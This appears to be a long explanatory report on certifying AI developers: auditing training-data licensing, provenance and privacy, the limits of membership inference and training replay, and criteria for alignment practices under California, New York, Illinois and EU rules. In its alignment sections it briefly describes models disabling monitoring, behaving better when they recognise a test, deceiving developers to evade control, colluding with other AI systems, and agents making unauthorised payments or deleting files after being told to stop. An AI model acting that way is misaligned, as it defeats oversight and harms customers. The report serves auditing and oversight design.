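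For the strict criterion, a designer could start with the Data Provenance Standards, released in 2024 by the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies. They specify information that should accompany a dataset, grouped under source, provenance and use, including who issued the data, how and when it was generated, its licence, where to find any consent documents, and its intended use. The standards give companies a common format, but a supplier can still enter false information, so someone has to check a sample of entries against the original contracts.

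Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, called AB 412, a Californian bill that would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on, practically impossible to obey. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to compare the works with, and owners can register some works without making a copy public. This is a strong objection to making developers identify every copyright owner, but a much weaker one to making them record the web address, date and terms of each download, which their own software can do as it collects the data. Requiring these records for older datasets is harder, because they can't be reliably recreated if they weren't kept at the time.

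OLMo's developers would come close to passing the strict provenance criterion, since outsiders can examine Dolma, the dataset they trained it on. A company that had licensed all its data but kept poor records would fail.

### When the criteria conflict

The sharpest conflict is between privacy and provenance. Suppose Maria asks a developer to delete her blog from its training data. If the developer erases every trace, an auditor can't later find out whether last year's model used the blog or how the developer got it. If the developer keeps a copy for the auditor, it hasn't fully honoured her request. One of the GDPR's exceptions to the right to erasure covers data that a company must keep under another law, but a voluntary certificate doesn't create such a legal duty.

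A reasonable compromise is to delete the text but keep a short entry with its source, the dates of collection and deletion, and the models trained on it. Even this entry may be personal data if the blog's address contains Maria's name, so the scheme should limit who can see it and for how long. The scheme should also state that deleting the text does not remove what existing models learned from it.

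Data collected with permission can also violate privacy. According to Newsroom America, WIRED reported in November 2026 that data brokers were encouraging companies to sell their internal emails, Slack messages and other files to AI labs, mentioning fees of up to $2 million in their pitches. An employer may well own the copyright in its employees' work emails. It could license them under a contract that satisfies Fairly Trained, and an employee who had written to a colleague about her divorce would have no say.

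Stricter filtering can also make conditions worse for workers, because removing violent or private material may require more people to look at it. A scheme that includes stricter filtering criteria should also limit workers' exposure to this material and require support for them.

### Does ethics demand more than the law?

Many developers think a scheme should require only legal compliance. Stability AI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that AI development was a "socially beneficial" use of existing content, protected by fair use. I think the best argument for this position is that copyright law already balances the interests of creators against those of people who want to learn from their work, and a private scheme that treats lawful training as unethical is an attempt to give rights-holders a veto that no legislature has granted them. A licensing requirement could also entrench the largest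 AI companies, as Mullin argues AB 412's record-keeping burden would, because a company with billions in revenue can afford a newspaper's archive more easily than a university lab can.

Newton-Rex's best argument is about consistency. Developers need computing power, skilled staff and training data, and he does not see how they can justify spending millions on the first two while taking the third for free. Public opinion is mostly on his side. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* found that 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed training on copyrighted work without explicit consent. Saying so in a survey requires no sacrifice, and a majority can be wrong, but the practitioners' answer is striking because free data makes their work easier.

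Legal remedies also leave out people with much the same moral claim as those they compensate. The *Bartz* settlement covers only books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent that were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The court overruled objections from authors who had not registered, although pirating a book wrongs its author just as much whether or not it is registered.

Copyright law on AI training is unsettled. In *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, Kupferschmid (2026) counts over 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, most of them involving fair use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that US courts treat the use of a work, its acquisition and the effect on its market as separate questions, and the question of market effect remains open. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the judge found the training transformative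 but wrote that authors might well win if they proved that AI-generated substitutes were diluting their market.

A certifier has no authority to settle these disputes, but it can establish whether a developer bought a novel, licensed it or downloaded it from a pirate site. Criteria based on such facts will still be usable after the next court ruling, and buyers who disagree about ethics can use the same findings. I would therefore base the criteria on these facts and avoid words such as "fair" in the certificate's name.

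### Grades instead of one pass mark

A scheme can also report how far a developer has gone. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a "maturity matrix", a rubric for judging both how a team built an AI system and how well it turned out. They tried their framework on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They describe the results as early evidence. Their matrix covers AI systems in general, but a designer could apply the same idea to training data. For permission, the grades might look like this:

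| Grade | What the auditor has established | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Some copies came from pirate sources | The pirated library in *Bartz* |
| 1 | The developer obtained every copy lawfully | Printed books, bought and scanned |
| 2 | It also respected opt-outs | A web crawl that obeys robots.txt and avoids paywalled pages |
| 3 | Every work is licensed, openly licensed, in the public domain or the developer's own | A model that meets Fairly Trained's rules |
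| 4 | Individual creators also agreed to the training and its terms | Recordings made for AI training by singers who each signed up |

The grade should reflect the worst significant source, because licensing a million books does not excuse pirating 50,000 others. The scheme should also publish separate grades for permission, privacy, labour and provenance. If it averaged them, a developer with 0 for labour and 4 for everything else would get the same score as one with 3 for everything, and a buyer would not see that the first had failed its data workers.

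Grades make the certificate harder to read, and companies will advertise their best grade. A scheme can limit this by setting a minimum for each subject and requiring holders to display all four grades together. A public broadcaster could then require a grade 3 on permission, while a hospital might care more about the privacy grade.

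## Checking claims about training data

Fairly Trained relies mostly on applicants' written answers. An auditor who wants stronger evidence can test the finished model for traces of its training data, repeat parts of the training, or examine the developer's files, which contain most of the useful evidence.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a language model on 10 million documents from 200 sources and wants a certificate that it had a licence for all of them.

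The auditor first asks for a full inventory of data sources, including users, brokers and other AI models. For each source, the inventory should give the number of documents, how and when the company got them, and which models trained on them. Unlike some ISO/IEC 42001 audits, this one requires access to the raw data.

The company should freeze the inventory before it learns which documents the auditor will check, so that it can't tidy up only those. It can freeze the inventory by giving the auditor a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the same order to check a contractor's training work. The contractor seals its records before the auditor draws a random sample.

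Next, the auditor matches each source to a licence or another legal basis. For a licence, the auditor reads the contract to check who signed it, whether it covers AI training, and when it started and ended. Dates also matter for web pages, because many sites have changed their robots.txt files since 2023 to keep out AI crawlers, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. A page that was open to crawlers in 2022 may be closed now.

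The auditor then draws a sample of documents and traces each one to its origin. This can reveal problems that are not apparent from a contract with a newspaper, such as an article by a freelancer who never gave the newspaper the right to license it for AI training.

The next step is interviews, which Kim and colleagues combine with a review of data, models and test results because each gives an incomplete picture. They wrote separate questions for each group, from company leaders to the people the system affects. For a data audit, the most useful people to interview are probably the engineers who ran the downloads and the suppliers who sold the data. An engineer might mention a folder missing from the inventory.

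Finally, the auditor checks the inventory for missing data by comparing it with records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as download logs, storage bills and payments to brokers. Training logs also show how many tokens, or word fragments, the model processed. If the logs show 13 billion tokens and the listed documents add up to 10 billion, the company either repeated some documents in training or left some out of the inventory. The auditor should also look for files that no model trained on, since the criterion on lawful acquisition covers those too.

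Software can do some of this work. *Towards a Framework for Supporting the Ethical and Regulatory Certification* (Kovac, Neumaier and colleagues, 2025) describes CERTAIN, a European project with 19 partners. Its software is meant to automatically log a dataset's path through development and check the log against certification criteria. The main components were still prototypes in 2025, with seven pilots planned. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to tie such records to a particular model. The developer signs a list of the datasets, code and settings it used, along with a hash of the finished model file. A customer can then confirm that the list belongs to the exact model it downloaded.

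As with any provenance record, someone still has to check that the entries were true in the first place.

### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose a share *p* of the documents violates the criteria. A random document is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random documents are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

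(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an auditor finds no violations in a sample of 300 documents, the violation rate is below about 1%. With a clean sample of 3,000, it is below about 0.1%. The size of the dataset hardly affects these bounds, as long as it is much larger than the sample, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 violations in a dataset of 10 million documents. A single violation in a sample of 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If reviewers notice only half of them, the bound for a clean sample of *n* documents doubles to 6/*n*.

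A simple random sample can easily miss one bad source. Suppose 199 of the company's sources are licensed and the other consists of 5,000 pirated books, or 0.05% of the documents. A random sample of 3,000 documents has a 22% chance of including none of them. If the auditor instead takes 15 documents from each of the 200 sources, the sample is still 3,000 documents, but it is certain to include pirated books.

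The drawback is that finding no violations in 15 documents only puts a source's violation rate below about 18%. If one in ten of a source's documents is unlicensed, a sample of 15 will miss the problem about a fifth of the time. The 3/*n* bound also no longer applies to the whole dataset, because small sources take up as much of the sample as large ones. A sensible auditor would therefore take some documents from every source, more from those that look risky, and the rest at random from the whole dataset.

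Xia and colleagues tested when it helps to check suspicious items more often. Their system checks more of the training steps that look unusual, while still checking others at random. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, it flagged 9 of 15 steps in which they had changed a training setting, but only 1 of 15 steps that they had skipped. On a smaller model, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two cases where it worked well, but took 38% longer than random sampling in a case where none of the bad steps looked suspicious. An auditor's hunches about data suppliers could fail in the same way.

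No sample, however large, can include a document that is missing from the inventory.

### What audits of real datasets have found

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins and compared the original licences with those on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. The group published its corrections in a searchable tool. In 2024 it studied about 14,000 web domains and found that within a year website owners had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, to AI crawlers. An auditor therefore has to check the licence on a download page against the terms that applied when the developer collected the data.

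Hong and colleagues looked for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Its creators released it in 2023 with a download tool that blurs faces by default. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items, although 21.4% of the image links no longer worked.

To find résumés, the researchers searched the text inside images for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and "cover letter". This gave them 3,634 images, which they narrowed by hand to 805 legible résumés that did not look fake. They matched 168 of these to a LinkedIn profile or another public page on at least three details. From this they estimated, with 95% confidence, that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such images.

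To test the blurring, the researchers ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original software had found none, and a manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of them. That implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the full dataset. This range and the one from the keyword search cover only sampling error. Both methods also miss cases, so the true numbers are probably higher.

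A sample of 300 images would probably have been enough to discover the blurring problem, because it affected almost 1% of images. The résumés were much rarer, at about one in 76,000. An auditor who checked 3,000 random items would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any, and would probably have certified a rate below 0.1%. That would have been correct, but the dataset would still have contained people's addresses and birth dates.

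Scanning the whole dataset with software and checking the hits by hand works better for rare but serious violations. The manual check is essential because the privacy scanner that Hong and colleagues used also flagged random strings of digits as account numbers.

### Testing the model for traces of its data

If the inventory may be incomplete, an auditor could try to check it by testing the model itself. Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in a model's training set. Most versions measure how well the model predicts a text, since models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. But a model can also predict a text well because the text is full of clichés. Stronger tests therefore use extra "reference" models, some trained with the text and some without it, to measure how much training on the text improves prediction.

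Researchers usually report accuracy as an AUC, the probability that the test gives a random training item a higher score than a random item from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Early tests for whether a text was in a model's training data seemed more accurate than they were. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training items and articles from after 2023 as outside items. A simple program could tell most of them apart by their vocabulary, without using the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, removed this shortcut by comparing data that a model had already been trained on with data that it would be trained on later. They ran six published tests on language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

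The same problem affects audio. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 on a set of speech recordings, but a classifier that used only the sound of the recordings, without the model, reached 0.998. For video models, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best AUC of 0.68.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used much more computing power. They trained over 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters each. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for models trained on their data once, as is common in large training runs, and rose to 0.80 for a model trained on the same data ten times. For one model, 287 of the 1,000 documents that the test rated most likely to be training data were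 not in the training data, so a certifier that accused developers on this basis would often be wrong.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that even a much better test could not prove that a model trained on a given item. A convincing test must rarely flag a model that did not train on the item. Measuring how often it does so would require training the same model again without the item. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data, and could not afford the training if they did.

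Comparing the item with similar texts does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and was as likely to pick "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability than one about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites all discuss Harry Potter.

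A certifier has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the developer's files. But if the developer has hidden some data, the certifier knows no more about that data than outsiders do, and retraining a frontier model to check the developer's claims would still cost far too much.

Zhang and colleagues do accept three other kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random string planted in the data. Suppose a newspaper chooses one of 1,000 random strings and hides it in the code of its web pages. If the model did not train on those pages, the chosen string has at most a 1% chance of being among the ten to which the model assigns the highest probability. A scheme owner could ask publishers that have opted out of AI training to plant canaries, and certifiers could test for them. The publishers would have to plant them before the developer collected its data, and a developer could try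 to filter out odd-looking strings.

Another way to check whether a model was trained on a text is to look for a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice. Zhang and colleagues cite tests that work when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark, but few publishers supply 5% of a large model's data.

The third method is extraction. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. But failing to extract a text is not evidence that the developer left it out. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of the 713 documents that their test had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Extraction also cannot show where the developer got its copy, which mattered most in *Bartz*.

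### Repeating parts of the training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a more direct check called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor a training transcript: the data in training order, the code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at regular intervals). The auditor then checks whether training on that data would have produced that model.

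The most reliable way to check a claim about training data is to repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the developer's saved copy. Hardware noise normally causes small differences. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original training, so the auditor repeats only a few segments.

A test that needs less computation can cover every segment. A model's memorization of data is strongest just after it trains on that data, so each checkpoint should predict documents from the latest segment unusually well. If it doesn't, the developer may have faked the checkpoint or not trained on the data.

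The developer must also use a hash of the dataset to set the order in which the model reads the data. Changing even one document would change the order of all the others, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same model. If the auditor tests 1% of the data, the memory and ordering tests together take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one experiment, they added undisclosed computer code equal to 5% of the data in a training segment. The memory test did not detect the code, because an auditor cannot test documents that nobody has disclosed. But the model changed more than usual during that segment, and repeating the segment's training revealed the discrepancy.

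A developer could still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows that data in advance. If the method worked on frontier models, an auditor could confirm that most of the training matched the inventory, but could not rule out that the developer had also trained on a few thousand pirated books.

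Several projects took the idea further in 2026. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model with about a billion parameters whose training anyone can repeat, step by step, with exactly the same result on ordinary computers. Making the training exactly repeatable slowed the main calculations several times over, and the model trained on roughly a tenth as much text as a comparable open model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of the training. This lets an auditor check whether a run included or excluded particular data, and has been tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters. The prototype by Xia and colleagues caught a false record in a random audit of a 7-billion-parameter model, but it covers only fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model.

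All of these methods require someone to see the data or the model. Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove how it trained a model while keeping the data and the model secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) outlines such a proof for fine-tuning, tied to a list of approved sources. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider this too computationally demanding for the full training of a large model. They point out that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition network, and even GPT-2 took 18,000 steps in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. Their own system proves facts about the finished model, such as its score on a test that the auditor chooses. It is much faster, but the proof doesn't cover the training data.

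### Which claims a certifier can vouch for

A certifier can best support claims about documents it can read, and has the hardest time supporting claims about data the developer says it does not have.

| Claim | Best available evidence | How far a certifier can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Every source in the inventory has a licence that covers AI training | The contracts | With confidence, although the licensor may not have held all the rights |
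| Few documents from those sources violate the criteria | A random sample, plus some documents from every source | With confidence, up to a stated bound such as 0.1% |
| The dataset contains no personal data | A scan of the whole dataset, with manual checks | Only for small or simple datasets; for a web crawl, it can give an estimate |
| The model trained on a particular text | The developer's records, a canary or a long word-for-word extract | With confidence if the evidence turns up; its absence shows little |
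| The model trained on the data in the inventory | Training logs and repeated segments | Fairly well for small models with complete records; for frontier models, mostly on the developer's word |
| The model trained on nothing else | Token counts, download logs and interviews | Mostly on the developer's word |
| The company has no other copies | A search of its storage, and interviews | Mostly on the developer's word |

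A certificate should show buyers which claims the auditor checked and which it accepted on the company's word. For a company with 200 data sources, it could state that the auditor read all 200 contracts, found no violations in 3,000 randomly chosen documents, and relied on the chief executive's signed statement that the inventory of sources was complete.

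## Writing the criteria for alignment practices

Criteria for training data can be based on facts about how the developer obtained it, but alignment has no agreed measure, and people disagree about what a model should be aligned with. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate risks. A model that helps a user defraud his business partner, for example, follows the user's intent but violates human values.

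Regulators have mostly worked around this by measuring capabilities instead. Companies that sign the EU chapter normally define tiers of risk and use them to decide whether to release a model. They must base the tiers on the model's capabilities and may add its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois also call for developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It is easier to test whether a model can write malware than whether it would do so against its developer's wishes, but a certificate for alignment practices has to cover both.

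### Conduct, results and promises

Suppose a developer sells an agent that pays a company's invoices, and customers worry about payments that nobody approved. A scheme owner could write a criterion about the developer's conduct, requiring it to test the agent for unauthorised payments before each release and act on what it finds. The criterion could instead set a required result, such as unauthorised payments in fewer than one in 1,000 test tasks. Or the scheme could let the developer publish its own limit and check that the agent stays within it.

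Conduct criteria have the same advantages as a management system certificate, since auditors already know how to check them and they still apply when the model changes. But a developer can meet them by faithfully running a poor test, and even one that follows the best current practice may release a misaligned model, because researchers don't know which practices are sufficient.

Test results are closer to what the customer cares about, and a developer can't produce them by writing a policy. But the score depends heavily on who chose the tasks, and a developer that knows the tasks can train for them. A model may also behave better because it recognises the test, a problem called evaluation awareness. Even without these problems, a clean result doesn't rule out errors. By the 3/*n* rule, an agent that makes no unauthorised payments in 3,000 random test tasks probably has an error rate below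 0.1% on tasks of that kind. If it pays 200,000 invoices a month, it could still make up to 200 unauthorised payments a month.

If certification checks whether a developer kept its own promises, the scheme owner doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The auditor compares what the developer wrote with what it did, and can catch a company that drops a safeguard because a rival is about to launch. An obvious objection is that the developer chooses the standards it is judged by.

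### The problem with writing your own exam

This objection is strong against the current laws. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. The law doesn't set the thresholds. A committee of the California Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency.

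If a developer promises not to release any model that disables its monitoring in more than 1% of tests, releasing one that does so in 2% would break its framework and expose it to a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises that senior staff will "carefully consider" the test results could release the same model and probably still comply. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, which gives a developer's lawyers another reason to take the numbers out of its framework.

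A developer can also change the framework it is judged by. All three state laws give it 30 days to publish a material change, with a justification. As written, they seem to let a developer relax a limit, release the model the next day and tell the public almost a month later. A certification scheme should require developers to publish a change before it takes effect, and auditors should judge each release by the framework that applied when testing began.

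There is still a good case for using promises. A single test written by a regulator in 2025 would already be out of date, and publication at least lets outsiders compare developers' limits. The state laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so a developer that publishes a strict framework and ignores it risks breaking the law.

Signatories to the EU chapter must assess, at least once a year, both their adherence to their framework and its adequacy, meaning whether its measures suit their current models and those they expect over the next 12 months. Developers make this assessment themselves. Illinois requires an outside auditor, but the audit mainly covers compliance. A scheme could have the outside auditor assess adequacy as well. The auditor could compare the framework with those of other developers and ask for a written explanation wherever it is laxer.

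### Where to find existing criteria

| Instrument | Starts to apply | Deadline for reporting incidents | Anonymous channel for staff | Outside audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | No |
| Illinois Act | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 | 72 hours | Required | Every year |
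| EU safety and security chapter | Voluntary, published July 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Given as an example of good practice | Not required, although outside evaluators normally test the models |

The three state laws also set a 24-hour deadline if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's law resembles California's, but its requirement for detail could matter a great deal. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to make it harder for developers to keep their frameworks vague. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 27 March 2026, according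 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protection, but legislators dropped both.

The state laws are a poor source of criteria for everyday alignment failures because they concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The harm from the pharmacy chatbot that gives one patient after another the wrong dose would not meet this definition.

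A designer will find more to use in the EU chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's list of model propensities includes misalignment, disregard for legal duties, harmful resistance to goal changes, and collusion with other AI systems. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely on examples the developer chose. Signatories must also give suitable outside evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

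The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the full Code, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone. Meta is not listed. A company can comply with the AI Act in other ways, but the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that enforcement through requests for information, access to models and recalls starts on that date.

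### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as two of them. Covered companies must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

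The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the safety framework, the report that accompanies each new model, quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Other sections cover reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, so an auditor could leave these out, although the safety framework must cover how the developer responds to incidents.

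The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real power to implement the framework. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law does not define "internal controls". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and a documented procedure for escalating incidents. Depending on how thorough or cautious the auditor is, this part of the report could examine whether the safeguards make sense or only describe the organisation chart.

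The law gives the auditor fairly broad access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. This may sensibly protect security secrets, though an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of pages of test results with the framework. A certification scheme could let the auditor keep notes in a locked room at the developer's office.

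Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer chooses what to redact, and can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It should describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper finds no provision giving the state an explicit right to see the unredacted report. However, the Act exempts any unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

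The emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. For other violations, such as failing to hire an auditor or violating its own framework, only the attorney general can sue the developer, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about the published findings than the fine, if the findings aren't too heavily redacted.

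A certifier could use the audit report as evidence and spend its own time on the adequacy of the framework, the staff channels and the less catastrophic failures. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the first compulsory one. A new scheme could offer such trials in 2027 to find out which of its criteria auditors can apply.

### A draft set of criteria

A workable scheme could start with six requirements, each tied to records that an auditor can ask for.

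| Requirement | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| A published statement of how the model should behave | The public text, with dated versions and a reason for each change |
| Alignment tests before release and before extensive internal use | A test plan dated before the tests, all results for the exact version, random transcripts, and the decision that followed |
| Monitoring of deployed agents | A log of alerts showing what staff did about each one, and a list of activity that nobody monitors |
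| Incident reporting | A register of incidents and near misses, with the times of discovery and reporting |
| Protected channels for staff concerns | The policy, employment and severance contracts, and an anonymised log of concerns and responses |
| A named person or committee able to stop a release | The board resolution granting this power, and minutes of every release decision |

Most of these requirements concern what developers do, while the statement of intended behaviour is a promise about how their systems will behave. The scheme would require developers to disclose their test results but would not set a general pass mark, because today's tests are not precise enough to justify one.

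A developer's statement of how its model should behave needs to be specific enough for an auditor to test, unlike "Our model is helpful and safe." Under the EU chapter, signatories tell the AI Office which principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and on which topics it should refuse. They also provide its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. They may have to publish only a summary of the report that contains this information. A certification scheme should require the statement itself to be public, because customers need to know what the developer promised.

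*SpecEval* (2025) shows how a certifier could use such a statement. Its method generates test material from individual rules in developers' published specifications, then checks whether the specification, the models' answers and the verdicts of models acting as judges are consistent. If a developer's own model decides that its answers break the developer's rules, the developer has little basis for objecting that the certifier imposed outside standards. The method covers qualities such as empathy and optimism as well as the usual safety topics. Judge models can make mistakes, so people should check a sample of their verdicts. *SpecEval* treats consistency as a minimum, and a developer could improve its model's consistency by deleting the rules the model breaks. The scheme should therefore list topics that every statement must address.

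**Tests before internal use.** A developer's newest model may start working inside the company long before customers get it, perhaps on the software that monitors other models. The state laws require frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that it gets around the developer's oversight, but they don't define "extensively". A scheme could require testing before a model is allowed to change the company's code or work for more than an hour without a person approving its actions.

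**Monitoring.** The ten topics in the state laws do not explicitly include monitoring agents after release. The EU chapter does require it, and its suggested methods include reading a model's hidden reasoning and analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. An auditor could check the alert log by having an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action in a test account, then seeing whether anyone notices. The company's managers would need to agree to this drill in advance without telling the monitoring team when it will happen.

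**Incidents.** Under the state laws, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that keeps deleting a customer's files after the customer tells it to stop probably would not qualify. A scheme's register should include such cases, as well as what the EU chapter calls near misses, when a serious incident could have happened but did not. The reporting deadline should run from when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident, as it does in New York and Illinois, so that a slow investigation does not extend it.

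**Staff concerns.** California and Illinois require large developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. These rights cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who watched an agent mislead a customer would probably not qualify, so a scheme should include all employees and contractors. It also can't judge a reporting channel by the number of complaints, because an empty log could mean that staff have no concerns or that they are afraid to raise them. Anonymous surveys, which the EU chapter suggests, would help an auditor tell the difference.

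None of the four instruments expressly gives a named person or committee a veto over releases. The EU chapter comes close, since signatories may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Under its model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. A scheme could go further by requiring anyone who overrules a decision to stop a release to do so in writing, with a copy to the auditor. The auditor should then choose a release that somebody objected to and trace what happened to the objection. If the minutes of ten releases contain no objections, the auditor will probably learn more from interviews than from reading further minutes.

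### Whose values does the certifier endorse?

A general-purpose developer's chatbot might answer questions about abortion by setting out the main positions and declining to choose between them, while a Catholic publisher's chatbot might defend the Church's teaching. If each chatbot does what its developer's published statements describe, a certifier that called one aligned and the other misaligned would be taking a side on abortion, which it has no particular authority to do.

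The usual reply is that the certifier should certify practice against a declared target, confirming that the publisher stated how its chatbot should behave, tested whether it does, and corrected the failures. This requires skill in testing and auditing, which a certifier can acquire and an accreditor can check. It also accommodates developers and customers with different values.

However, a developer can declare a bad target. A lender could publish a statement saying that its chatbot steers customers towards the most expensive loan they will accept. If the chatbot does this reliably, it gets a perfect score. The borrowers had no say in the target, and some will see the word "alignment" on a certificate and assume that the chatbot acts in their interest.

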